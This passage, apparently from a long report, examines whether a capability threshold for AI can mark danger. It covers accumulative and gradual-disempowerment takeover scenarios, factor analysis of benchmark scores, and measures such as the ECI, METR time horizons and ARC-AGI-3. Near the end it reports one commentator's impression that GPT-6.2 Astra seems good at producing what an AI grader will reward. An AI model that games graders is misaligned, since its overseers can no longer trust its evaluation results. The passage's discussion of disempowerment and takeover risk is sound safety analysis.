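Someone could accept all this and still believe that a sufficiently capable system would be dangerous almost anywhere. A formula from Sienicki and Sienicki helps separate the two claims. They add up the factors relevant to one route to catastrophe, including terms for how pairs of factors interact, and use the function 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)) to convert the total, *u*, into a score between 0 and 1. They warn that this score isn't a probability and that they have no measured values for any of the terms.

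Suppose only capability (*c*) and access to the outside world (*x*) matter, and that *u* = −5 + 2*c* + 6*cx*. These numbers are also invented. A system with *c* = 1 and no special access (*x* = 0) scores about 0.05. Full access (*x* = 1) raises the score to about 0.95, although the system is no more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this situation. But a system with no special access also scores about 0.95 if its capability rises to 4.

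This argument depends on the term 2*c*, which represents the harm a system can do without special access. If that term were zero, a system without such access would score less than 0.01 however capable it became, so context could always make it safe.

In ordinary settings the term is unlikely to be zero. People read what a model writes and act on it, so a model without any tools can still persuade someone or explain how to make a weapon. A system whose output nobody saw would be safe, but there would be little reason to build it. OpenAI's rules already treat hacking ability in roughly this way, requiring safeguards for a model at the Critical level even before its release.

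So even if danger depends on context, there could still be a level of capability above which no ordinary setting is safe. That level is hard to locate because defences also change. The dangerous level of hacking ability will rise if banks and power companies use new models to repair their software, and it will fall if companies connect models to more machinery or someone publishes a model's weights.

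### Harm without a decisive moment

Most accounts of AI catastrophe include a moment when things go irreversibly wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this part of the definition, writing that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts this "decisive" picture with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares the process to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to a large total.

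Her main example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, governments watch almost everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems would end civilisation alone, but each leaves people less able to deal with the others. A population that no longer trusts official information, for example, will respond badly to a blackout.

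Kasirzadeh still expects societies to have tipping points, which she compares to a glass shattering under increasing pressure. In her account, these lie in the economy or the political system, so nobody would find them by testing a model. She mentions expert opinion, historical trends and regular monitoring as ways to estimate where they are, but leaves that work to others.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without a final shock. It argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on people. Consumer spending is around 70% of American GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work.

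If AI does people's work more cheaply, companies and states depend on people less. Companies that insist on close human supervision lose business to companies that don't. People stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes replacing them more necessary. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. At first, people might remain rich while making fewer of the important decisions. In a worse version, AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power or any model making a sudden leap in ability.

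### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both accounts describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. They include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that might slow it down, such as protest, regulation or open political conflict. All of these are common in history, so he considers the scenarios unlikely to unfold as written.

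The criticism is fair, though somewhat overstated. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens do resist surveillance, and governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that companies which profit from replacing workers will spend part of the profit on influencing politics and culture. Both accounts include opposition, but it always loses, and neither gives strong evidence that it must lose.

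A bank with sound finances can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks the expected approach of a technological threshold could cause a similar break in society, which he calls a social singularity. If he is right, a company's claim to have built AGI could have large effects even if Narayanan and Kapoor are correct that nothing special has happened inside the machine. Governments might seize data centres, or rivals might abandon their safeguards, only because they believed that a line existed.

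### A general agent made of narrow parts

The argument for gradual disempowerment depends on generality more than its name suggests. Looms and calculators also replaced human work without making humans unnecessary, so Kulveit and colleagues have to explain why AI would be different. They argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may compete with people across nearly all cognitive work. If AI competed in only half of that work, displaced workers could move to the other half. The argument therefore depends on AI becoming broadly capable, but this doesn't have to happen at any particular moment.

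A broad range of abilities could be spread across many systems. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a collection of AI services could do whatever people expect a single superintelligent agent to do. Each service would perform a limited task, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or checking another service's work. Some would develop new services when customers wanted something that no existing service could do, and AI development itself might become largely automatic.

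Drexler offered this as a safer alternative to a general agent, since no component needs lasting goals or a broad understanding of the world. It also makes a line harder to find. A collection that can build a service for any new domain meets the definition of general reasoning, because it can learn to solve problems nobody prepared it for. Yet an inspector who tested the components one at a time might find only narrow skill.

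The proposal weakens the claim that a single general reasoner is necessary for catastrophe. It doesn't show that generality is irrelevant, since a collection of services would be far more limited without those that create new ones. Drexler expected people to decide what the collection is for, but Carlsmith's example of an automated chief executive shows how a company could hand that decision to the services too.

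### Drink-driving and speed limits

A capability threshold for AI can be useful even if progress is continuous and danger rises smoothly. The risk of a crash increases steadily with the amount of alcohol in a driver's blood, and nothing special happens at 0.08%, the legal limit in most American states. Utah's limit is 0.05%, and the federal limit for commercial lorry drivers is 0.04%. These limits are partly arbitrary, but they give police a reason to stop a driver before he hits anyone.

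The danger from AI is harder to measure than the danger from drunk driving. Police can estimate blood alcohol with a breath test, and researchers know how dangerous a given level is because they have compared drivers who crashed with drivers who didn't. Nobody has records of AI catastrophes to compare. And if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, there is no single quantity for an AI test to measure. That would be a more serious problem for a general-reasoning threshold than the lack of a sudden jump, although developers could still set separate limits for separate abilities.

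A rule can account for context more easily. Britain's speed limit is 70 miles an hour on motorways and only 20 or 30 on most town streets, but this variation doesn't make speed harmless or limits pointless. A rule for AI could likewise allow less capability where a system has more access or weaker safeguards, as the framework for open-weight models already does.

Neither kind of limit would prevent harm that accumulates. Every driver can be sober and obey the speed limit while traffic still warms the climate, so governments that want to control emissions have to measure the total. For gradual disempowerment, the equivalent measure might be labour's share of income, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to fall towards zero if AI takes over most work. A government could decide in advance to act when that share dropped below some level. But if it waited for an unmistakable fall, workers might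 already have lost much of the bargaining power they would need to reverse it.

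## Whether AI models have one general capability

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to a general threshold because an overall score depends on how someone weights the separate abilities. The objection is much weaker if models that beat their rivals at one thing usually beat them at everything else. Several researchers have tested this with factor analysis, and almost all of them found that a single dimension accounts for most of the differences between models. The cause of that dimension is much less clear, and the finding is poor evidence for the all-or-nothing ability that Ruthenis describes.

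### From a table of scores to one dimension

The researcher starts with a table that has a row for each AI model and a column for each test. Tests use different scales, so the researcher rescales each column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where the standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the average. A model with 1.5 in the coding column scored 1.5 standard deviations above the average model in the table on coding. The rescaled score doesn't show how many questions the model got right.

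The researcher next calculates the correlation between every pair of columns, which gives 66 correlations for 12 tests. The researcher then looks for the first component, which is the weighted sum of the tests that spreads the models out the most. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone would increase the spread. Researchers measure this spread as variance, the square of the standard deviation. Each rescaled column has a variance of 1, so *k* tests have a total variance of *k*, and the first component's share of the total is its own variance divided by *k*.

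Suppose that all *k* tests correlate with one another at the same positive value, *r*. No test stands out, so each gets the same weight, 1/√*k*. Each test then contributes 1/*k* to the variance of the sum, which makes 1 in total. Each test also contributes *r*/*k* for every other test it correlates with. There are *k*(*k* − 1) of these contributions, which add up to (*k* − 1)*r*. Dividing everything by *k* gives the first component's share:

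(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*

For 12 unrelated tests, where *r* is 0, the first component accounts for about 8% of the variance, or one test's worth. That share rises to 36% when *r* is 0.3 and to 81% when *r* is 0.79. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured an average correlation of 0.79 between 12 benchmarks and found that the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. This is slightly below 81%, probably because Zhu averaged correlations between the models' ranks, whereas the component depends on their actual scores.

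A large first component is therefore the same finding as high correlations between the tests. As the number of tests grows, the formula's result approaches *r*, so a first component that explains 80% of the variance means that the tests correlate at roughly 0.8.

Factor analysis in the strict sense treats each test score as the sum of a contribution from one or more underlying factors and a remainder specific to that test, which might come from confusing instructions or wrongly marked answers. Many researchers report the largest factor's share of the "common" variance, which excludes the remainders, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with shares of the total variance.

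Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep. One strict method, parallel analysis, compares the real table with random tables of the same shape and keeps only factors larger than chance would produce. A looser rule keeps every component with a variance above 1, which means the component captures more variance than a single test does.

### One large factor in almost every study

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply factor analysis to large language models, using 29 models from 2021 to early 2023. They found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, though models that were strong in comprehension tended to be strong in the other two. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models from a public leaderboard of open models and found a general factor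 that affected all 12 of their tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used thousands of models from a later version of the same leaderboard.

Open models are mostly smaller than the leading commercial ones. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and Zhu's study avoid this limitation by using scores from Artificial Analysis, an organisation that tests both kinds. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collects scores for major releases, mostly from developers' own reports. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compiles results for 60 models on an unusually wide range of tasks.

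| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, the largest with 33% of common variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor with about 66% of total variance |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Five factors, the largest with 72% of common variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% of total variance |
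| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | A first component with 90% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | A first component with 79.4% of total variance |

According to Krakauer, the first component of a set of mental tests typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's scores. A single dimension therefore seems to account for more of the differences between AI models than of the differences between people.

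Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a similar pattern in the benchmarks it follows. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If maths scores predict coding scores almost as well as they predict other maths scores, it is hard to show that maths tests measure a distinct mathematical ability.

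The eight factors that Maimon and colleagues found differ from the other results in large part because of their method. They used the looser rule for keeping factors and required the factors together to explain 85% of the variance. They also treated the factors as uncorrelated. Zhu, who allowed factors to correlate, warns that keeping them independent can spread shared variance over several factors. A large general factor could then appear as several smaller ones. Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the uniquely correct number, although they recovered much the same eight factors when they left out 30% of the models.

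### Claudiness and other departures

The smaller dimensions matter because a dangerous model might stand out on one of them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after the general dimension, using the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number. The first component accounted for about half the variance, less than in most of the studies above, and gave a positive weight to every benchmark listed.

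The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but poor at vision and advanced maths. Five versions of Anthropic's Claude were at the top, while GPT-5 and other OpenAI models were at the bottom. Epoch AI links this to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, and infers that a company that focuses on one area doesn't automatically get exceptional results in others.

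Zhu tested whether such smaller dimensions are useful by trying to predict scores on one benchmark from scores on the other 11. The data came from a July 2026 snapshot of 421 model configurations, each a model at a particular setting for how much it reasons. The main tests used only the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools, and Zhu wanted to know whether these "economic" benchmarks measure anything that a general score does not.

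Parallel analysis, the usual standard, kept a single factor, and the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one. But three factors predicted economic scores slightly better than a simple average of the other 11 benchmarks did, accounting for 81% of the variance rather than 77%. This improvement was too consistent to put down to chance, and it also appeared on most of the other benchmarks. However, it depended on linear prediction methods. The simple average did better with methods based on decision trees, though these fitted the data less well.

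The two tests don't contradict each other, because a second dimension can improve predictions even if it is too small for parallel analysis to keep. Ignoring the separate results would make little difference to a rough ranking of all 96 models, but they could help someone choose between two models with the same general score.

### Did reasoning models split the general factor?

Krakauer argues that the general dimension has weakened as developers have specialised. He grouped models by release date and analysed four benchmarks in each period: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programming tasks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance from March 2023 to March 2024. Its share then fell to 80%, and to 64% after September 2024, by which time OpenAI's o1 and other models that reason at length before answering had arrived.

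The last period has only four models, compared with eight and seven in the earlier periods, and Krakauer acknowledges that four is too few for a statistical test. When he pooled the periods, adding models one at a time in order of release, the first component stayed above 90%.

Saturation might also explain the fall. When the best models all score close to the maximum on a test, their scores barely differ, and the remaining differences are partly noise, which lowers the test's correlations with other tests. By late 2024 the leading models were near the maximum on several of these benchmarks, so the fall could have occurred even if their abilities were as closely linked as before.

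Krakauer also removed the first component from scores on five benchmarks and found an average correlation of −0.24 between the remainders. He concluded that models gain in one ability at the expense of another. But most of this negative correlation comes from the arithmetic of removing the component. The first component weights the five tests almost equally, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, and a positive remainder on one test must be offset by negative ones on others. If the remainders for each test have equal variance and each model's remainders sum to zero, the average correlation between tests is −0.25, whether or not the abilities trade off.

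With the general dimension removed, competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming at 0.53. This suggests two clusters of ability beneath the general dimension, though 19 models provide only limited evidence for them.

### Newer models are better at everything

All these tables mix older models with newer ones, or small models with large ones, and this alone can produce a large first factor. Suppose one model released in 2023 scores 40 in maths and 50 in translation, and another scores 50 in maths and 40 in translation. Two models released in 2025 each score 40 points higher than these in both subjects. Within each year, the model that scores higher in maths scores lower in translation. Yet across all four models the correlation between maths and translation is 0.88, because both 2025 models beat both 2023 models in both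 subjects.

Researchers can correct for this by estimating each model's expected score on each test from its release date, then analysing only how far its actual score differs from that estimate. When Krakauer did this with five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, but all ten correlations between the benchmarks stayed positive. For example, models that were unusually good at maths for their release date also tended to be unusually good at programming.

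Zhu made a similar correction for release date and found that the largest factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point fall ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so the data are compatible with release date making no difference and with it making about twice the estimated difference. When Zhu used one row for each underlying model instead of a separate row for each of its settings, the share fell by 24.1 points.

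Kearns corrected for model size instead of date, measuring size by the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). The correction lowered the average correlation between scores on 19 short reasoning tasks, such as following shuffled objects or detecting sarcasm, from 0.64 to 0.48. By the formula above, that would reduce the first component's share of the variance from about 66% to about 51%.

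Kearns describes the dominant factor as a proxy for model size. In his preferred analysis, which accounts for size, that factor disappears, and the three largest factors have 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. But that analysis also rescales the scores so that differences near the top and bottom of each test count for more. When he rescaled the scores without accounting for size, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The lack of a dominant factor therefore seems to come from the rescaling, not from accounting for size. When Zhu applied a similar rescaling to different data, the first factor's share rose to 91.8%.

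So release date and size explain part of the general factor but probably not all of it. Correcting for them may remove too much, since newer models have better data and training methods. If these improved the models' general reasoning, correcting for release date would discard some of the ability researchers were looking for.

### Separate work on every skill

Models may also improve at everything because developers work on everything. Epoch AI contrasts two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is increase it. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, but developers pay for it all at once because customers want models that do many things.

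AlphaGo had a single skill, which fits the contingent world. Early large language models fit the deep world better, because training them to predict ordinary web text made them better than specialised programs at many language tasks. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world. It suggests that developers' spending on specialised training data for particular industries might be stronger evidence, though developers could be buying this data even if training on it carried over well to other tasks.

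This distinction matters more for the argument about danger than the exact size of the first factor. In the deep world, a company that trained its model only on harmless work could also make it better at dangerous work, as in the blue-cars analogy. In the contingent world, the company might keep its model from learning some dangerous skills by not training for them, even though the models on the market improved at nearly everything.

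### Shared training data or shared ability

Even if the general factor remains after every correction for models' age and size, its cause could be the material that models learn from. Krakauer points out that language models train on overlapping collections of internet text. A model that has learned more of this text, or learned it better, will score higher on tests of history, chemistry and programming, but it may be no better than other models at a problem unlike anything in the text.

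The psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised a related objection to Spearman's interpretation in 1916. He showed that tests could correlate because they sample overlapping sets of small abilities, even if no single ability underlies the scores. If each of 12 tests draws equally on 100 small, unrelated skills, and every pair of tests shares 79 of them, scores on any two tests will correlate at 0.79 and the first component will account for 81% of the variance. Zhu observed almost exactly this pattern, but in this example the "general ability" is only the number of shared skills a model has picked up.

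Ilić and Gignac preferred to describe their general factor as achievement rather than intelligence. Krakauer explains that they thought it resembled crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has already acquired. They found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. General reasoning is much closer to the fluid kind, so their factor may not measure it at all.

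One way to tell these explanations apart is to give models a test unlike anything in their training and see whether their scores correlate with the general factor. Epoch AI suggests this but points out that outsiders don't know what the models trained on, so they can't be sure which tests are unlike the training data.

Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running such an experiment. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and gave them to ten models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one test, the model must find the missing piece of a visual pattern. In another, it must search boxes for hidden tokens without looking in the same place twice, and in the third, it must sort cards by a rule that changes without notice. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks, which suggests a broad ability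 or at least a very broad set of shared skills.

The picture version of the pattern test, however, correlated at only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks, although it is meant to measure fluid intelligence. The comparison covered at most ten models, so the true correlation could still be fairly high. Vision may also have been the obstacle, since models generally did worse when working from images. On the box-searching test, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the picture came with a text description that added no new information. The low correlation is therefore a reason to doubt that the general factor covers every ability, but it isn't good evidence that models lack abstract reasoning.

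### What a common factor can show about general reasoning

Factor analysis measures differences between models, so it can't detect anything they all have in common. Adding 30 points to every model's maths score, for example, leaves every correlation unchanged. The general factor might be exactly the same size whether all the models could reason generally or none could, so its size doesn't establish whether AI has reached general reasoning.

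A large first component in models' test scores doesn't show whether general reasoning is all-or-nothing. If half the models in a table had crossed Ruthenis's line and were much better at everything as a result, the scores would correlate strongly and the first component would be large. The scores would also correlate strongly if every model had a slightly different amount of an ability that grew smoothly. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would have to check for a gap in the models' distribution along the component.

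Krakauer gives each model a score from 0 to 100 on his first component. Llama 2 70B Chat scores 0, GPT-3.5 Turbo 14, GPT-4 58, GPT-4o 86, and o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 both score 100. These scores don't suggest two separate groups. But 0 and 100 mark the worst and best models in a sample of 19, so 100 doesn't correspond to any particular level of reasoning. Ruthenis could also reply that every model in the sample was below his threshold.

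Ruan and colleagues, whose work Kearns describes, found some evidence against sudden jumps. They reduced scores on seven benchmarks to three components and used these to predict performance on harder tasks, including some abilities that earlier researchers had thought appeared abruptly in large models. Their method extrapolated from weaker models to stronger ones and was more accurate than predictions based on model size or training compute. At least some apparent jumps were therefore foreseeable from gradual improvement on other tasks. These results don't rule out a future jump of a kind that no model in the data had made.

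The choice of models also limits the conclusion. AlphaGo and the specialised protein models are missing from these tables because they can't take the tests. If researchers could include them, each with a high score in one column and nothing in the rest, the general factor would shrink. So its size among language models is not evidence that dangerous biological skill requires broad ability. Kearns also questions whether language models form a population in the statistical sense, since companies may release only the ones that do well in their internal tests.

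Within these limits, the finding partly answers Chilson and Schwitzgebel. If 12 tests all correlate with one another at 0.79, total scores on six of them will correlate at about 0.96 with total scores on the other six, so the two rankings will agree closely. At the 0.48 that Kearns found after correcting for size, the totals would still correlate at about 0.85. For language models and tests like these, the choice of weights therefore matters less than in examples with a few sharply uneven systems.

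An overall score can still be badly wrong about one ability. In the same example with 12 tests, a model's result on a single test would typically differ from what the first component predicts by about 0.44 standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, roughly one result in 40 would be more than 0.86 standard deviations better than predicted. These figures assume that the ability resembles the ones in the table. Factor analysis provides no estimate of the error for an ability that no benchmark in the table covers.

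## How general capability is measured

A rule that takes effect at some level of general reasoning works only if someone can tell when a model has reached that level. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so researchers can combine many results into a single score and rank models by it. But regulators need more than a ranking. They would want a measure that shows how well a system handles domains nobody prepared it for, has room above the best current models, is hard for developers to game, and is related to the risk of harm. None of the six main candidates meets all four requirements.

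### One score from many benchmarks

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so no single test can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes such comparisons possible by linking benchmarks together, and it now uses 41 of them.

The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, *C*, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

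score = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

The formula gives a score of 50% when a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If *α* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, a model two units above scores 88%, and a model one unit below scores 27%. A benchmark with a larger *α* has a steeper curve, so a small gain in capability raises the score a lot.

Two real results show how the linking works. GPT-5 mini, at its medium reasoning setting, scored 78% on a mock version of a school maths competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder maths benchmark. If *α* were 1 for both tests, the model would be 1.27 units above the first and 1.45 below the second, so FrontierMath would be 2.72 units harder. Suppose an older model took only the mock competition and scored 27%, while a newer model took only FrontierMath and scored 50%. The older model would be one unit below the first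 test and the newer model would be level with the second, so the newer model would be 3.72 units more capable, although the two never took the same test.

Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale.

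Scores on the current scale rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 143 for o1 in December 2024, 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length.

Two newer models now lead the ECI. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026), and Zvi puts it level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on that index. Fable leads by three points on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines a different set of benchmarks. That lead disappears if Fable runs one notch below its maximum reasoning setting, so the ranking of the two best models depends on their reasoning settings.

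If a law required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), nobody could be sure whether it applied to Fable 5, whose score of 162.5 has a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. An error of three points equals two or three months of progress at the current rate. A model could also cross the threshold without changing, because Epoch AI re-estimates every score when new results arrive and may one day revise the anchors. A highly specialised model may get a low ECI score even if it is very capable in its field, so the law might not cover a dangerous biology model.

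Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Epoch runs some tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards, which limits the distortion from developers who publish only their best scores.

High scores don't guarantee good work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models, including the two leaders, real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but unwise. It solves extremely hard problems but misjudges what the user wanted, and it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will reward. This is one commentator's impression, but a model like that would do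 better on benchmarks than in use.

### Where people would fall on the scale

An ECI score of 167 doesn't show whether a model is more or less capable than a person. One group of researchers tried to find out by rebuilding the index with humans added as test-takers, in nine tiers from an average person to committees of experts.

Most people solve nearly all the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI, a forerunner of ARC-AGI-3, but do little better than guess on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale can't represent both patterns, because whoever ranked higher on it would have to do better on both tests. The researchers could keep a single scale only by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

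They then modeled each test-taker as having four abilities instead of one, which predicted left-out scores much better. Based on which benchmarks depended most heavily on each ability, they named them fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capability, and "legacy" question-answering, which covers older tests that nobody has run on recent models.

By late summer 2026, the best models were probably above every human tier, including domain experts, in scientific knowledge and reasoning. On one set of chemistry questions about hazardous substances, domain experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. But such questions reward broad recall and are a much weaker test of whether anyone can do science. On agentic tasks, the models had just about reached the level of a skilled generalist. In fluid intelligence, the ability closest to general reasoning, they had probably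 passed the average person but not domain experts. If the trend continued, they would reach that expert level in spring 2027.

These placements are shaky. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, so the researchers had to assume, for example, that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything. Even with such assumptions, four of the ten runs of the analysis put the human tiers in different places, and in those runs the models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence.

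*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, offers an explanation for why the single scale fails here. One axis can summarise people because human brains resemble one another, and another can summarise language models for the same reason, but the two axes point in different directions. In the essay's example, a bat scientist might report that humans have astonishing vision but atrocious sonar. A law that set its threshold at "human level" would therefore have to specify which human ability it meant, because models may reach human level in different abilities years apart.

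### How long a task a model can complete

METR's time horizon avoids arbitrary units by measuring capability in minutes. METR times skilled people as they do a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then records which tasks each model completes. It fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the value of *t* at which its chance of success is 50%. The formula is almost the same as Epoch AI's, with log *h* as the model's capability and log *t* as the task's difficulty.

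A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and an *α* of 0.7, using base-2 logarithms, has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, about 80% for a 15-minute task and about 20% for a four-hour task. Its "80% horizon" is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of the usual 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is suited to deciding which tasks can be safely delegated. A threshold meant to prevent harm may need to use a success rate below 50%, because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once.

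The 50% and 80% horizons can show different amounts of progress. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released less than three months apart, the 50% horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719, an increase of 145%, while the 80% horizon rose by only about 40%.

METR now has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. In May 2026 it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above that length are unreliable with its current tasks. Testers need plenty of tasks close to the length at which a model fails half the time. Without them, the estimate depends on the shape of the curve at shorter lengths, which can produce odd results. If someone edits the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed, its estimated horizon falls by about 25%, because the better results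 on short tasks make the fitted curve steeper and it drops to 50% at a shorter length.

The human timings are uncertain too. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors on tasks from METR's codebase. A task that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take someone who knows the code 12 minutes, and a model's time horizon depends on which of the two METR timed.

A threshold on the time horizon would be easier to explain to a legislator than one on the ECI, because "can do a month's work alone" has an obvious meaning. METR is among those who treat a month as an important level. But a working month is about 167 hours, roughly ten times the longest horizon METR considers reliable. Someone would have to write and time much longer tasks before that threshold could be used, and paying skilled people to spend a month on each one is expensive. METR also warns that performance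 on its fairly tidy computer tasks doesn't translate directly to other kinds of work. A month-long horizon in programming would show that a model can keep working without help, which matters for loss of control, but not that it could learn virology.

### One release on two scales

Opus 4.6 also shows how much the choice of scale affects the apparent size of an advance. It scored 426 minutes higher than Opus 4.5, which scored 293, so measured in minutes, this one update was a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined. On the ECI, the same update added 5 points, about a fifth of the gain from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

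The models were the same in both cases. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, neither picture is right, because nobody has a scale on which each extra unit always means the same increase in capability. Degrees Celsius work that way for temperature, but exam marks don't for mathematics, since someone who scores six out of ten isn't 50% better at maths than someone who scores four.

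Epoch AI claims that the ECI is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay argues that this linearity comes from the formula rather than the data. The logistic curve counts an improvement from 27% to 50% as one unit and one from 50% to 88% as two, but other curves would fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. The formula also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, which is not quite true.

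Time horizons look more objective because they are measured in minutes, a real unit, but the time people take seems to grow exponentially with a task's difficulty. A maths doctoral student might take an hour over an exam question that would take a layman weeks with the textbooks, yet few people would call the student hundreds of times better at maths. If completion times do grow this way, a model that improves steadily will have an exponentially growing time horizon, and the curve partly reflects how long humans take. The essay treats this as a matter of interpretation. Someone could equally insist that time is what matters and that steady improvement on a test is really exponential progress.

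The strongest evidence that AI progress sped up in 2024 is that both measures show it, but the tests themselves may partly explain this. Benchmarks released since then separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older ones, and many of them cover the maths and programming at which reasoning models excel. METR's tasks change in a similar way, from single steps that take moments to longer jobs. Steady progress would appear to accelerate on both scales once models reached the sharper tests. WeirdML, an independent benchmark that doesn't mix old tests with new, shows no acceleration, which fits this explanation. But the first reasoning models arrived at about the same time as the new tests, so a real acceleration would look much the same.

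The "no good y-axis" argument is a stronger objection to forecasts than to thresholds. A rule that applies to every model at least as capable as Opus 4.5 only requires ranking models correctly, and benchmarks do that roughly right even by the essay's account. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models. But a developer can't infer that a model ten points below a dangerous level has a comfortable safety margin, because nobody knows how much capability ten points represents at that part of the scale.

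### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing general reasoning as defenders of the concept define it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, puts a model in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions. The model has to find out what its moves do, work out what counts as winning, and then win. Human testers solve essentially all of the environments. The foundation counts moves as well as wins, so a model gets less credit for finishing a level if it uses more moves than a person would.

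ARC-AGI-3 resembles the invented games that one of Ruthenis's commenters proposed as a test for general intelligence. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, less than six months after the release.

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* attributes the difference to the harness. The foundation's standard harness erases a model's private reasoning after every move, to compare models from different companies on equal terms. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed and lets Astra keep its reasoning between moves. With this harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels.

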